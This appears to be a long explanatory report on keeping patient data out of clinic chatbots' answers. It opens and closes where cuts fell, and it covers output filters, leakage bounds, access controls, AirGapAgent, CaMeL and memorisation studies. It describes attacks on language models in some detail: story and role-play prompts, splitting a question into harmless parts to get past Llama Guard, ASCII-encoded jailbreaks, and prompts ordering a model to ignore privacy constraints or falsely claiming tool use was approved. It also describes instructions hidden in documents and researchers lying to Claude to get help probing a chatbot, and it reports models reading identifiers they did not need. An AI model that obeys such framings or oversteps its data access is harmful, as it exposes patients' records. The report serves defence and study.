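| Rewriting each message | Gemma 4 12B | 1% | 8% |
| Rewriting each message | Granite 4.2 8B | 42% | 91% |
| Training on whole exchanges | Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 0% |
| Training on whole exchanges | Granite 4.2 8B | 0% | 0% |

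Rewriting works much like an output filter that edits one message at a time. With Gemma, it seemed to protect privacy almost perfectly until the researchers linked the visits. PrivMeSA, the method in the last two rows, rewards the local model for revealing little over a whole consultation. It also gave more accurate clinical predictions than either alternative, so protecting privacy doesn't always reduce usefulness.

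The attacker in the registry test can look up every patient's details, which few neighbours can do. But a clinic's daily list is far shorter than the registry. In a list of thirty names, "a woman in her sixties with a morning appointment" may be enough to identify one patient.

The choice of test can also make a filter look better than it is. In *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) edited clinical texts by swapping words that indicate a person's sex, such as "he" and "she". A model guessing the person's sex was misled in 74% of cases, so the swap scored as more private than deleting the words. When the researchers told the model about the swap, its average confidence in the correct answer rose from 25% to 77%. Renaming Helen as Ellen Brown has the same weakness, because anyone who knows about the substitution can reverse it.

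Duong and colleagues also changed the model that did the guessing, which changed the result in 124 of 504 comparisons between edited texts. Only five of these reversed direction, and the other 119 gained or lost statistical significance. A clinic that tests a filter with a single attacking model should therefore not rely heavily on small differences.

### Answers that appear word by word

Most chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text while the model is still writing it. Filtering only the complete answer makes the user wait, but a filter that checks the text as it appears may release part of a disclosure before the model has written the rest. In the second scene, "the woman at 10:40" looks harmless until the receptionist mentions a test result several sentences later.

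Exact matching is the filter that works best when users see the answer as it is generated. The software can stop a five-word match before the user sees any of it by holding back only the latest four words. It can also intervene while the model is choosing its words. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) describes a method that does this and guarantees that a model never reproduces its training text word for word. Near-copies still got through, sometimes when the user wasn't trying to extract training text.

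A judge needs more text. Guan and colleagues' judge divided long answers into overlapping passages, and their analysis of its errors suggests it could miss information spread across several sentences. The judge checked finished answers, so this is only indirect evidence about streaming, but a filter that checks one sentence at a time would have the same difficulty. Anthropic's exchange classifier, described earlier, reduces the problem by rechecking the whole exchange as the answer grows, but it can't retract words the user has already read.

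An appointment assistant doesn't have to stream its answers. A 100-word answer is about 130 tokens, which a model writing 50 tokens a second would finish in under three seconds, so the clinic could wait for the full answer and check it once before showing it. A word limit would make this check easier and also reduce leakage.

### How much a nod reveals

The nod is the hardest of the three scenes to filter because the secret never appears in the answer. A truthful yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information, and it reveals a full bit only when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Each full-bit answer halves the remaining possibilities, so *n* of them can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities. Twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish 1,048,576 possibilities, and sixteen are enough to find a date of birth within the last hundred years.

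Most questions split the possibilities less evenly. If the probability of "yes" is *p*, the answer carries on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

bits. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 1% chance that Helen has hepatitis C. A truthful answer then carries only 0.08 bits on average, because it will almost always be "no". But if the receptionist nods, he has learned the whole secret from one question. A filter that limited the average number of bits could allow exactly the answer that harms Helen.

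An assistant that sometimes makes things up reveals less per answer, and the neighbour needs more questions. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, calculate the minimum. If the secret is one of *K* equally likely possibilities, each reply leaks *I* bits, and the attacker accepts a probability ε of being wrong, the number of queries is at least

((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1) / *I*.

For a million possibilities and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives 18 queries if each reply leaks one bit, and about 180 if each leaks a tenth of a bit. It assumes that the replies are independent once the secret is fixed. These figures are lower limits, so an inefficient attacker will need more queries.

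Kaneko and Baldwin tested how the number of queries an attack needs depends on the information leaked, using seven models and attacks such as extracting system prompts. When the attack adapted to each reply, the number of queries fell in proportion to the information leaked, as the theory predicts. Attacks that used fixed rewordings needed far more queries. Attackers who could see only the answers needed about a thousand queries, but those who could also see the model's written reasoning needed a few dozen. Operators therefore have to either hide this reasoning or filter it as well as the answer.

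### Can any output filter be complete?

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue that no output filter can guarantee that a capable model keeps a secret. They distinguish syntactic filters, which check the text for patterns, from semantic filters, which check its meaning.

Their main proof concerns semantic filters. Suppose the user asks the model to write a forbidden answer in a code that the user can reverse. The coded answer means the same thing to this user, so the filter should block it too. But for any harmless-looking text, some code would turn a forbidden text into it. Without the code, a filter can't rule this out, so it would have to block everything to guarantee that no forbidden answer gets through.

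The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes and that the filter checks only the answer. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the strict result doesn't apply to a filter that also checks the user's message. The user normally has to explain the code, and a classifier that checks the whole exchange may recognise the explanation. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* describes cryptographic limits on input filters, and similar limits apply to output filters in some natural settings.

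The 2023 paper's second argument also applies to syntactic filters. In a "mosaic prompt", the user asks for harmless pieces in separate conversations and then combines them. In the extreme case, the filter permits only two answers, but these can still reveal the secret, as the receptionist's nod does. The user tells the model to treat one answer as 0 and the other as 1, then extracts the secret one bit at a time.

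A user can do this only if he knows which pieces to ask for and how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a model that will output any letter of the alphabet. This doesn't help a user extract a secret, because he would need to know the secret already to put the letters in order. The condition protects some secrets but not a diagnosis, because the neighbour can easily find a list of diseases and ask about them one by one.

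Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tested inference from permitted answers. An attacking model split a dangerous question about biology or chemistry into innocent-looking ones, put them to a second model and combined the replies. Llama Guard 3 checked every message and every reply. The researchers scored an attack by how far it increased the attacker's confidence in the correct answer, using

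*p*ₐ log(*p*ₐ / *p*ᵦ),

where *p*ᵦ is the confidence before the attack and *p*ₐ the confidence after it. On biology questions, splitting scored about twice as high as the request-rewriting method PAIR. The scores were 0.95 against 0.43 with one attacking model, and 0.59 against 0.28 with another. Splitting also triggered fewer alarms. On chemistry, its advantage was statistically clear with only one of the two attacking models. The secrets were general scientific knowledge, not facts about a patient.

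The researchers also describe a defence that guarantees a limit on expected leakage. The software gives the real answer with probability *t* and a blank one otherwise, with *t* set low enough to meet the limit. A strict limit makes the assistant much less useful. Suppose that any single answer could leak up to one bit, and the clinic wants to leak no more than one bit over twenty questions. If the answers are independent, each can leak 0.05 bits on average, so *t* is 0.05 and the assistant leaves 95% of its answers blank, for legitimate users as well as attackers.

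One practical defence is to monitor many conversations together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that compares new requests with related earlier ones. It detected 85.0% of simulated cyberattacks spread over many conversations, compared with 68.3% for a standard monitor. It also flagged 4.3% of harmless conversations, and the paper concludes that the monitor does not solve the problem. *TwinGate* (2026) tracks the parts of a split-up request even when nothing shows that they came from the same person. The clinic has an easier task because its users log in and its software can count how often one account asks about other people.

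Patient data differs from knowledge about chemistry. A chemistry teacher and a poisoner may need the same facts, so any filter that limits one will limit the other. The neighbour, however, has no legitimate use for any fact about Helen. The clinic can withhold all of them from his session without making the assistant less useful to him, and if her record never enters the context, no series of questions can extract it. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) similarly recommend access controls and other computer security methods instead of better filters.

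### When a refusal is an answer

The guarantee for random blank answers holds only if the attacker learns nothing from a blank. An ordinary filter often breaks this condition, because whether it blocks an answer depends on the secret.

If the assistant replies "I can't discuss Helen Brandt's record" when she is a patient and "I can't find that person" when she isn't, the first reply confirms that she attends the clinic. At a clinic for addiction or HIV, that may be all the neighbour wanted to know. The assistant should use the same wording for every name, such as "I can only help with your own bookings". It should also take about the same time to reply, since a delay could show that the software had found a record and then blocked it.

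The filter that compares answers with records can create a subtler leak. If it blocks a scene only when the patient's diagnosis matches Helen's, the neighbour can ask for one scene in which the patient has diabetes, another in which she has asthma and a third in which she has hepatitis C. He learns Helen's diagnosis from which scene is blocked, even though the assistant took nothing from her chart. A more accurate filter makes this leak worse. Streaming can give a similar hint if the text stops just as the receptionist reaches the result.

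To avoid this, the clinic has to base the refusal on something other than the secret. It could block every scene that gives a medical condition to a named person, even if the person isn't a patient or doesn't have the condition. The nurse could still rehearse with "Patient A", but not with a realistic name. Helen's questions about her own result would need an exception based on her login. That exception reveals nothing to her neighbour, because it depends on who is asking and not on what her record contains.

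## Keeping protected data out of the model's reach

A refusal that depends only on who is asking reveals nothing about Helen Brandt's record. The clinic can extend this idea to every answer its assistant gives. If her neighbour would get the same answers whatever her test result was, he can't learn the result from them, however good his story is.

To state this exactly, let *S* be the secret, *q* what the neighbour types, and *a* everything he observes in return, including delays and error messages. The condition is that

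P(*a* | *q*, *S* = *s*) = P(*a* | *q*, *S* = *s*′)

for every *q*, every *a* and every pair of possible secrets *s* and *s*′. The answers can still vary, because the model chooses its words partly at random, but their probabilities can't depend on the secret. By Bayes' rule, the neighbour's belief about the secret after he reads an answer is

P(*s* | *a*, *q*) = P(*a* | *q*, *s*) P(*s*) / Σ P(*a* | *q*, *s*′) P(*s*′),

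where the sum runs over all possible secrets *s*′. Under the condition, P(*a* | *q*, *s*′) is the same for all of them, so it cancels and leaves P(*s*), his belief before he asked. Suppose he thought there was a 1% chance that Helen had hepatitis C. After a scene in which the receptionist announces exactly that, he should still put the chance at 1%, because the assistant was just as likely to write the scene if Helen had asthma.

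More turns don't help the attacker, because each new message can depend only on what he already knew and on earlier answers, which revealed nothing about the secret. In Kaneko and Baldwin's formula, the number of queries the attacker needs grows without limit as the information leaked per reply approaches zero.

Security researchers call this property noninterference. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) defines it as secret inputs having no effect on public outputs, except through approved channels. The clinic needs that exception because its assistant has to tell the neighbour that 10:40 is taken, which depends on Helen's booking. The answer doesn't depend on her test result unless the clinic reserves certain slots for hepatitis patients, in which case the list of free times would reveal something about that result.

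Testing can't establish the condition, because testers can't try every message, but the clinic can build the software so that the condition holds. A model's answer depends on its context, its weights and chance. If the software assembles the neighbour's context without using Helen's result, and the weights don't contain it, nothing he types can make the answer depend on it. The result would then be as safe with a model that went along with every story as with one that refused them all.

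### What this requires of each part of the system

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Even if the exact wording never leaks, attackers can work out many of the rules by watching how the chatbot responds. Developers should keep passwords, access keys, user roles and permission structures out of the prompt. OWASP argues that the main danger is an application that leaves authorisation to the model, rather than the leak of the prompt itself. Ordinary code should make authorisation decisions, because it gives the same result each time and auditors can check it.

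OWASP's examples of rules that a system prompt might reveal include one close to the clinic's own, an instruction to refuse whenever a user asks about another user. The clinic can keep its rule to make refusals polite and consistent, but something else has to protect the record. In its August list of risks, OWASP (2026) renamed the risk of a system prompt leaking "hidden context exposure". Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that it now covers any context not meant for users that an attacker can read back, which would include the clinic's appointment list.

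Retrieval software has to apply the user's permissions before it searches. Suppose it searches every patient's record for the five best matches and then removes those the user can't see. When the neighbour searches for hepatitis C, Helen's record may take one of the five places, so he gets four results instead of five. He never sees her record, but he can infer from the missing result that some patient's record matched.

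Besides keeping each user's conversation memory separate, the software should store answers saved for reuse by account. If it stored them by question alone, the neighbour could ask "When is my next appointment?" and receive the answer written for Helen. Separate memory doesn't prevent every leak. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which instructions hidden in web pages extracted users' earlier conversations with their agents. With separate memory, this attack could expose a user's own history but not another patient's.

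A chatbot's tools should run with the user's access rights, not the clinic's. Where tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends separate agents, each with only the access its task requires. For example, a booking assistant would have a different login from an assistant that summarises charts for doctors, so no message could make the booking assistant open a chart.

Logs are easy to overlook because the model doesn't normally read them, but they can enter its context if developers add past conversations to the search collection to improve answers. The assistant could then retrieve one patient's words when answering another. The clinic still needs a log of which records the assistant opened, for whom and for what task, but it should keep this log outside the collections the assistant can search.

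### Rebuilding the clinic's assistant

In the original design, the software loaded the day's whole appointment list into every user's context. A safer version could work like this:

1. The neighbour logs in, and the server verifies his account.
2. The server looks up which patients this account may act for, which in his case is only himself. It stores their identifiers in the session, where neither he nor the model can change them.
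3. The model has a tool that lists appointments but accepts no patient name or number. When the model calls it, the server adds the identifier from the session.
4. The server returns the date, time and clinician for each booking. It leaves out the reason for the visit, because nobody needs it to move an appointment.
5. Another tool returns free times, without any details of the bookings that fill the rest of the day.
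6. If the model asks to move a booking, the server checks that the booking belongs to the patient in the session before changing anything.

The assistant can now write the neighbour's scene at the reception desk. Any diagnosis the receptionist reads out is invented, because the context contains no entry for Helen. Asking about "the woman with the 10:40 appointment" doesn't reveal her details either. If he says he is Helen's doctor, the model may treat the claim as true, but the tool will still return only his own bookings.

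The tool in step 3 does not accept a patient name, which avoids a possible leak. If it accepted one, a story could lead the model to enter "Helen Brandt". Even if the server rejected the call, the rejection could reveal that she is a patient.

Legitimate users lose little. Helen's daughter, whose account covers two patients, can select one from a menu outside the chat, and the server checks her choice. A separate tool can return test results for the patient in the session, so Helen can read hers. The nurse can do her role-play with an invented patient, because the clinic no longer has a reason to block fiction.

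### AirGapAgent

The clinic's developers can write these rules in advance because booking an appointment requires the same few fields every time. A general assistant handles tasks that its developers didn't anticipate. Bagdasarian and colleagues designed AirGapAgent for this case, and it uses a language model to choose the data for each task.

In the restaurant example described earlier, an ordinary agent receives the user's full profile, the task and the outside party's question together. AirGapAgent splits the work between two models:

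1. The user describes the task, for example booking a table at a named restaurant.
2. A minimiser, which is a language model with its own prompt, goes through the profile field by field and decides which fields the task requires.
3. The minimiser passes on only those fields. It has not seen any text from the restaurant.
4. A second model talks to the restaurant, using the task description and the selected fields.
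5. If the restaurant asks for something else, the system can pass the request to the user, who decides whether to share it.

If *U* is the full profile and *t* the task, the minimiser produces a smaller set *U*ₘᵢₙ = *M*(*t*, *U*). The minimiser doesn't receive the restaurant's question *q*, so an invented emergency can't enlarge the set. The story may still influence the second model's output, but that model can disclose no more than *U*ₘᵢₙ.

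The agents should have withheld some of the data. The table shows how much of that data they withheld when the outside party asked directly and when it added a false context.

| Model | Ordinary agent, direct request | Ordinary agent, attack | AirGapAgent, direct request | AirGapAgent, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 97.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 97.6% | 92.0% |
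| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 97.0% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 95.7% | 90.9% |

This is one of the few experiments to combine invented situations, health data and a defence. But the models are old, the attacker could ask only one question, and the figures come from an easier, multiple-choice part of the test set. The figures are best read as evidence about the design, not as an estimate of what a current assistant would leak.

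AirGapAgent still lost some data under attack because the minimiser sometimes passed on fields it should have withheld. The second model was then the only remaining protection, and the attack was good at defeating it. On the full test set, the minimiser correctly withheld medications every time and mental health 97% of the time, but disabilities only 76% of the time.

AirGapAgent also withheld data that tasks needed. With Gemini Ultra and direct requests, it correctly answered 88.7% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary agent. The minimiser relied heavily on a precise task description. When the researchers gave it only a broad domain, such as "recommend", instead of a specific scenario, protection against direct requests fell from 96.8% to 68.6%.

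With open-ended questions, AirGapAgent's protection under attack was 84.2%, but the scoring makes this figure hard to interpret. An answer counted as protected only if it contained the expected refusal, so an invented answer counted as a failure. The minimiser withheld information about pets whenever it should have, yet only 30% of the answers about pets scored as protected. The second model can't have copied the withheld information, but it may have guessed from other fields or made something up.

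The clinic would have to change the design before using it. Bagdasarian and colleagues trust the user's description of the task because the user owns the data, but at the clinic the user is the attacker. If the neighbour wrote that his task was to prepare Helen's doctor for her visit, a minimiser that relied on this description would select her reason for visiting. The clinic's minimiser would therefore have to ignore his messages and use the login and a fixed list of purposes.

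### Reading more than the task needs

An access check determines whose record an assistant may open, but an authorised assistant can still read more of the record than its task requires. Lee and colleagues measured this in the experiment described earlier, which ran 374,000 trials on newer models than the AirGapAgent tests used. Five of the nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers, while the other four, such as looking up a phone number, did.

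The researchers combined the tasks with four system prompts. One encouraged the model to gather everything, one contained no privacy policy, one told the model to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, and the strictest contained an institutional policy based on HIPAA's minimum necessary standard. They also framed the request in seven ways, none of which was a story: a direct request, a claim to be a senior medical auditor, a demand for a particular data format, a declared emergency, an order to ignore privacy constraints, an instruction to open the full record first, and a claim that all tool use had been approved.

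Stricter privacy policies reduced how often most models opened identifiers unnecessarily. With the prompt that encouraged gathering, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in 13.8% to 96.9% of trials, compared with 1.3% to 6.7% under the strictest policy. GPT-5.5 did so in 20.9% of trials with the prompt that encouraged gathering, but never under either of the two privacy policies. Claude Opus 4.8 did not open them unnecessarily even with the prompt that encouraged gathering.

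Lee and colleagues use "silent access" for the reads described earlier that left no canary in the final answer. The table shows how often these occurred under the strictest policy, as a share of all trials in each column.

| Model | All seven framings | Order to ignore privacy constraints | Claim that tool use was approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2% | 3.4% | 12.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 1.1% | 7.6% | 0.0% |
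| Qwen3.6-Plus | 6.2% | 5.0% | 38.2% |

Under this policy, a false statement about procedure worked on two of the three models. The other framings, including the claim to be an auditor and the declared emergency, produced no silent access, except in one case where the user told GPT-OSS-120b to open the full record first. A clinic that tested its assistant only with impostors and emergencies could have concluded that the policy was sufficient.

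Reading identifiers did not clearly improve the assistant's clinical answers. A grading model gave the answers similar scores whether or not the assistant had opened identifiers, although a second grader agreed only moderately with those scores. For tasks like these, a hospital could probably remove the identifier tool without making the answers worse.

The tool in this experiment answered every request, so the study measured the models' restraint, not the strength of a hospital's access controls. The experiment also kept identifiers separate from clinical data, but real notes often mix them in free text. If a receptionist typed "hep C follow-up, call her daughter" into a general comments field, returning that field would expose the diagnosis even if the clinic left out the reason for the visit.

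### A check before each tool call

Lee and colleagues also tested a gate, a check that approves or blocks each request for identifiers before the tool runs. They applied three versions of the gate to the same 5,188 tool calls, which DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. Of these calls, 1,356 were unnecessary and 3,832 were necessary. None of the gates received the patients' identifiers.

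| Gate | Unnecessary calls allowed | Necessary calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro judging its own calls | 12 (0.885%) | 48 (1.253%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 22 (0.574%) |
| Fixed rule for each type of task | 0 | 0 |

Without a gate, silent access occurred in 3.72% of the trials that needed no identifiers. DeepSeek's own checks reduced this to about 0.02%, and the other two gates reduced it to zero. All 12 of DeepSeek's wrong approvals came when the user told the model to ignore privacy constraints, so the same wording sometimes worked on both the agent and the gate.

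These are best-case results. The researchers gave the gates the same criterion for necessity that they had used to label the tasks, and the fixed rule used the labels themselves. A hospital would first have to decide which tasks need which data, and clinicians may disagree. The calls came from one model, which had no chance to retry after a refusal. The researchers measured wrongly blocked calls only for direct requests and emergencies.

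If a hospital's assistants made 10,000 necessary calls on a busy day, the gate would block about 57 of them at Claude's rate. Some of these blocks could delay care, for instance by keeping a nurse from finding a phone number. Lee and colleagues recommend letting staff override a block if they give a reason that the system logs, because staff may otherwise find ways around the block. A written policy can also prevent necessary calls, even without a gate. Under the shorter privacy instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to make 15.4% of the identifier calls that its tasks required.

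A story could affect the two model-based gates, since both read the user's request and the agent's reasoning, but not the fixed rule, as long as the hospital's software sets the type of task. For example, if the neighbour opens the booking page, his task is booking, whatever he writes there.

### CaMeL and instructions hidden in documents

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a similar separation to agents that read untrusted documents. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant to summarise a letter from another hospital and email the summary to the patient's family doctor. Someone has hidden an instruction in the letter to send the patient's chart to a different address.

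In the design Tallam and Miller describe, a privileged model receives the doctor's request and writes the plan as a short program. It doesn't read the letter, so the hidden instruction can't rewrite the plan. A quarantined model reads the letter and must return its output in a fixed format. The software labels every piece of data with its origin and who may access it, then checks these labels against a policy before each tool call. The policy can block a message to an email address that came from the letter.

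Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL's designers assumed the user's own request is harmless. That assumption fits the doctor but not the neighbour, whose request goes straight to the privileged model. The labels could still protect Helen if a policy allowed only certain people to read her entry. But CaMeL checks the data that goes into tools and doesn't inspect the final answer, so the clinic would have to treat showing text to the user as another tool call and apply the policy to it.

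Information can also escape through the program's behaviour. In one of Tallam and Miller's examples, a program repeats a harmless request as many times as a secret number, so anyone who can see the access log can learn the number by counting the requests. An error that occurs only when the secret meets some condition reveals one bit each time the program runs. Running time can reveal information too. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting repetitions, handling success and failure the same way, and padding sensitive operations to a constant length.

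This protection adds delay because it requires running two models. Tallam and Miller estimate that an assistant reviewing ten emails could take more than ten seconds. They report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test suite for AI agents, though their reference for this figure is to a different paper. They propose asking for confirmation only when an action is risky, because people who see too many warnings start approving them without reading. They also recommend a formal proof that CaMeL satisfies noninterference. Such a proof would show that the software enforces its labels correctly, but a clerk could still have put the wrong label on Helen's record.

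### Wrong permissions and legitimate access

Every design in this section depends on an accurate list of who may see what. If the clinic once let the neighbour manage Helen's bookings while she was in hospital and never withdrew the permission, the server will give him her appointments when he asks directly. The same happens if a clerk merges two patients' records by mistake. The assistant can't detect either error, because the software treats him as an authorised user.

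Permissions are easier to test than written rules because the number of combinations of account type and data is finite and doesn't depend on how anyone words a message. The clinic can plant a canary in a test patient's record, log in with each type of account and request every kind of data the server offers. This would reveal a faulty access rule, but finding an outdated permission on one account requires reviewing the permission list.

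Correct permissions don't help when two people share an account, as Helen and her husband might on the family tablet. The clinic could require a fresh login before the assistant discusses test results or earlier conversations.

Some users also need the sensitive data. An assistant that helps Helen's doctor prepare for her visit has to read her chart, and its answers should depend on what the chart contains. The condition at the start of this section can't hold for the doctor, so the protection has to come from limiting what the assistant reads and where it can send information. If the neighbour took a job at the clinic and got a staff login, he could look up Helen's appointment without telling a story. Someone who checked the access log could discover this afterwards.

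One patient's record can contain another patient's private information. The chart of Helen's daughter may list "mother, hepatitis C" under family history. The server would correctly show the daughter her own chart, which would disclose Helen's diagnosis. Filtering by patient doesn't solve this, because the daughter's doctor needs the family history.

### A chatbot that exposed its conversations

A chatbot's operator can keep data away from the model but still leave that data open to everyone else. In *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, Madrid-García and Rujas (2026) examined a public chatbot that answered patients' questions about a disease. They don't name the disease or the developers. They falsely told Claude Opus 4.6 that they had built the chatbot, and it helped them look for weaknesses. They then confirmed each finding by hand with the developer tools in an ordinary web browser.

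Attempts to obtain the chatbot's system prompt included a request for a poem about its purpose, and the chatbot generally deflected them. But the website sent the full system prompt to the user's browser with every question, so a user could read it without tricking the model. As a visitor typed, the page also requested suggestions from the server, which returned questions that earlier users had asked.

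The most serious flaw was an interface that let anyone retrieve the 1,000 latest conversations without logging in. Each record held the patient's question, the chatbot's answer and the time. The records covered several months and contained no direct identifiers, but people often mention personal circumstances when they ask about their health. According to a published description, the chatbot did not store chat histories.

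Madrid-García and Rujas reported the problems in April 2026, and the developers took the chatbot offline. This single anonymous case doesn't show how common such mistakes are. It involved health data but required no story-based prompt. Neither a better-trained model nor an output filter would have closed the interface.

For patient-facing chatbots, Madrid-García and Rujas recommend that the server require authentication for every data source, keep the system prompt and settings private, and send the browser only the answer and safe citations. Operators should store no more of each conversation than they need, tell patients how long they will keep it, and commission an independent security review before launch. The clinic can start checking its assistant itself by opening it in a browser, asking a question and reading everything the server sends back.

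## When patient data is in the model's weights

Reading everything the server sends would not reveal a record the model learned in training. Suppose the vendor fine-tuned the model on the clinic's old notes so it would handle the staff's abbreviations better. The rebuilt assistant keeps Helen Brandt's entry out of her neighbour's session. But when he asks for a scene at the reception desk, Helen's chart has still influenced the weights that determine which diagnosis the receptionist reads out.

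### How fine-tuning stores a record

During fine-tuning, software runs the notes through the model and adjusts the weights to make each token more probable, given the tokens before it. For a note with tokens *x*₁, *x*₂, … it tries to reduce

−Σ log P(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁).

Much of the reduction in prediction error during training comes from patterns that many notes share, such as which drugs go with which diagnoses. But no general pattern predicts that "hepatitis C" follows "Helen Brandt". Training can make those words much more probable only by memorising a link between them and her name or other details of her case.

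*Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies a widely used definition of extractability to patient records. A string *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if a passage *p* of that length comes directly before *s* in the training data, and the model outputs *s* when it receives *p* and always picks the most probable next token. The clearest evidence of memorisation is recovering a canary, a random string planted in the training data, because a model can produce a common diagnosis without having memorised it but is very unlikely to produce a random string by chance.

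Access checks can't protect what a model has memorised, because everyone uses the same weights. Helen's result has no separate location in them that software could show to her doctor and hide from her neighbour. Jun (2025) notes in *Tailored Strategies for Applying Large Language Models in Clinical Settings* that hospitals can vary access to records by role but can't easily do so for what a model has learned. Deleting Helen's chart from the database doesn't change the weights. To be sure of removing her data, the developer would have to retrain the model without her notes.

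Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System to help diagnose disease. Diagnostic accuracy improved, but the models also reproduced 3,192 pieces of PHI from the training records. In 200 outputs reviewed by hand, the researchers found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive information, such as diagnoses and family relationships, that standard definitions of PHI exclude. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* criticises tests that supply the beginning of a patient's note and check whether the model continues it, because they assume that the attacker already has part of the note, whereas Helen's neighbour probably has only her name and a rough idea of her age.

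### Two rates from Seoul

In a study published in *NEJM AI*, researchers at Asan Medical Center in Seoul trained an LLM on the records of 26,434 patients from 2017 to 2021 and tested it with malicious questions. According to the hospital's *Security Breach Risk Assessment for Large-scale Language Models in Healthcare* (2025), the attacks got past the guardrail meant to stop the model from answering up to 80.8% of the time, and exposed original training data up to 21.8% of the time.

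Only the 21.8% rate measures disclosure. A model that answers despite its guardrail but invents the diagnosis has failed to refuse, but it has not revealed a patient's record. Both rates are maximums and may come from different prompts, so they can't be combined into one figure.

The 80.8% came from prompts written in ASCII code, which represents each character as a number. This method is closer to the Base64 attacks described earlier than to context embedding. A simple rule could block messages made up mostly of character codes with few false positives, because patients don't write that way, but no equally simple rule would catch the neighbour's scene. The study covers health data and a guardrail, but its highest guardrail figure is weak evidence about story-based prompts.

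Young-Hak Kim, one of the researchers, recommends healthcare-specific models that operate independently. Jun, another researcher on the study, suggests running the model on a server inside the hospital's network. This keeps data away from outside companies and can limit who sends messages to the model, but it doesn't change what the model can reveal to people who still have access.

### Asking for a named patient's conditions

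Kang and colleagues, whose MediRed guard models appeared earlier, tested what an attacker who knew only a patient's name could extract. They used a version of MIMIC-III, a public collection of de-identified hospital records, in which other researchers had replaced the missing names with invented ones. This version covers 45,107 patients. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned nine models, with one to eight billion parameters, to find the medical conditions in each note and match them to standard diagnosis codes. They then asked the models about patients in four ways, using 4,000 patients at a time.

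| Type of question | Highest rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, full name of a condition | 8.0% (BioMistral) | None |
| Open question, part of the name | about 11% (BioMistral and Mistral Instruct) | 2.2% to 5.6% for three models before fine-tuning |
| Yes or no, about a true condition | 85.8% (BioMistral) | 18.2% "yes" about false conditions |
| Choice of four conditions | 33.2% (Llama 3 8B) | 25% by guessing |
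| Male or female | 52.3% (Llama 3 1B) | 50% by guessing |

The 11% is the average share of a patient's conditions that the answer named at least in part. Any word of four letters or more could count, so "acute" or "disease" might score as a partial leak. Answers could also run to 500 tokens, and one that the paper gives as an example of a disclosure is an alphabetical list of about twenty illnesses, from allergies to rheumatoid arthritis, which would match something in many patients' charts.

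Models that had never processed the invented names still scored 2.2% to 5.6%, so much of the 11% could be guesswork. Fine-tuning raised the rate from 5.5% to 10.1% for Llama 3 8B, and by less for Llama 2 and Mistral. Some of that rise may reflect knowledge of which conditions are common in this hospital and how its codes describe them. Asking the models about patients whose notes were kept out of training would show how much. Kang and colleagues also report that rare conditions leaked more than common ones, which would matter for patients who are easy to identify, but the difference was at most about 0.2 percentage points.

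One comparison involved role-play. To choose a prompt for the open question, the researchers tested ten on two models. In one prompt, a doctor asks the named patient about symptoms and the model has to supply the patient's reply. It scored 7.3% on one model and 8.1% on the other, while plain requests and commands scored between 2.3% and 8.5%. A short statement followed by a heading for the model to fill in did better than any of these, at 13.1% and 16.7%. A story mainly helps an attacker get past a refusal, and these models may not have refused much anyway. But the test used a single two-line role-play with no other defence in place, so it can't show how a longer story would perform against a well-protected chatbot.

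### What a "yes" is worth

In the main yes-or-no test, every question named a condition that the patient had, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% without having memorised anything. The 69% for the smallest Llama 3 model therefore can't be interpreted on its own. Llama 3 8B said "yes" only 5.5% of the time.

Kang and colleagues asked BioMistral the same number of questions about false conditions, and it said "yes" to 18.2% of them. A model answering at random would say "yes" to half of each set, so BioMistral's answers did carry information, but it may have been about how common each condition is rather than about individual patients. The 100 most common conditions account for half of all the diagnoses in the data, and more than 6,500 others make up the rest. Kang and colleagues do not explain how they chose the false conditions. If they drew them evenly from the whole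 list, nearly all would be rare. A model that said "yes" to the 100 common conditions and "no" to everything else would then be right about half of the true conditions and wrong about only 1.5% of the false ones, without any information about individual patients.

The four-option test also casts doubt on the 85.8%. If BioMistral had classified each option separately with the accuracy it showed in the yes-or-no test, and picked at random among those it accepted, it would have chosen correctly about 67% of the time. It scored between 25.5% and 27.3%. The two results are hard to reconcile, but small models can do badly on multiple-choice questions for other reasons, so the gap doesn't prove that the yes-or-no result is an artefact.

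Even if both yes-or-no rates are accurate, an answer about a rare condition reveals little. Suppose they apply equally to every condition, and a share π of patients have the one in question. After a "yes", the probability that the patient has it is

0.858π / (0.858π + 0.182(1 − π)).

For a condition that affects 30% of patients, this gives 67%. For Helen's neighbour, who thinks there is a 1% chance that she has hepatitis C, it gives 4.5%.

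### How much the attacker must already know

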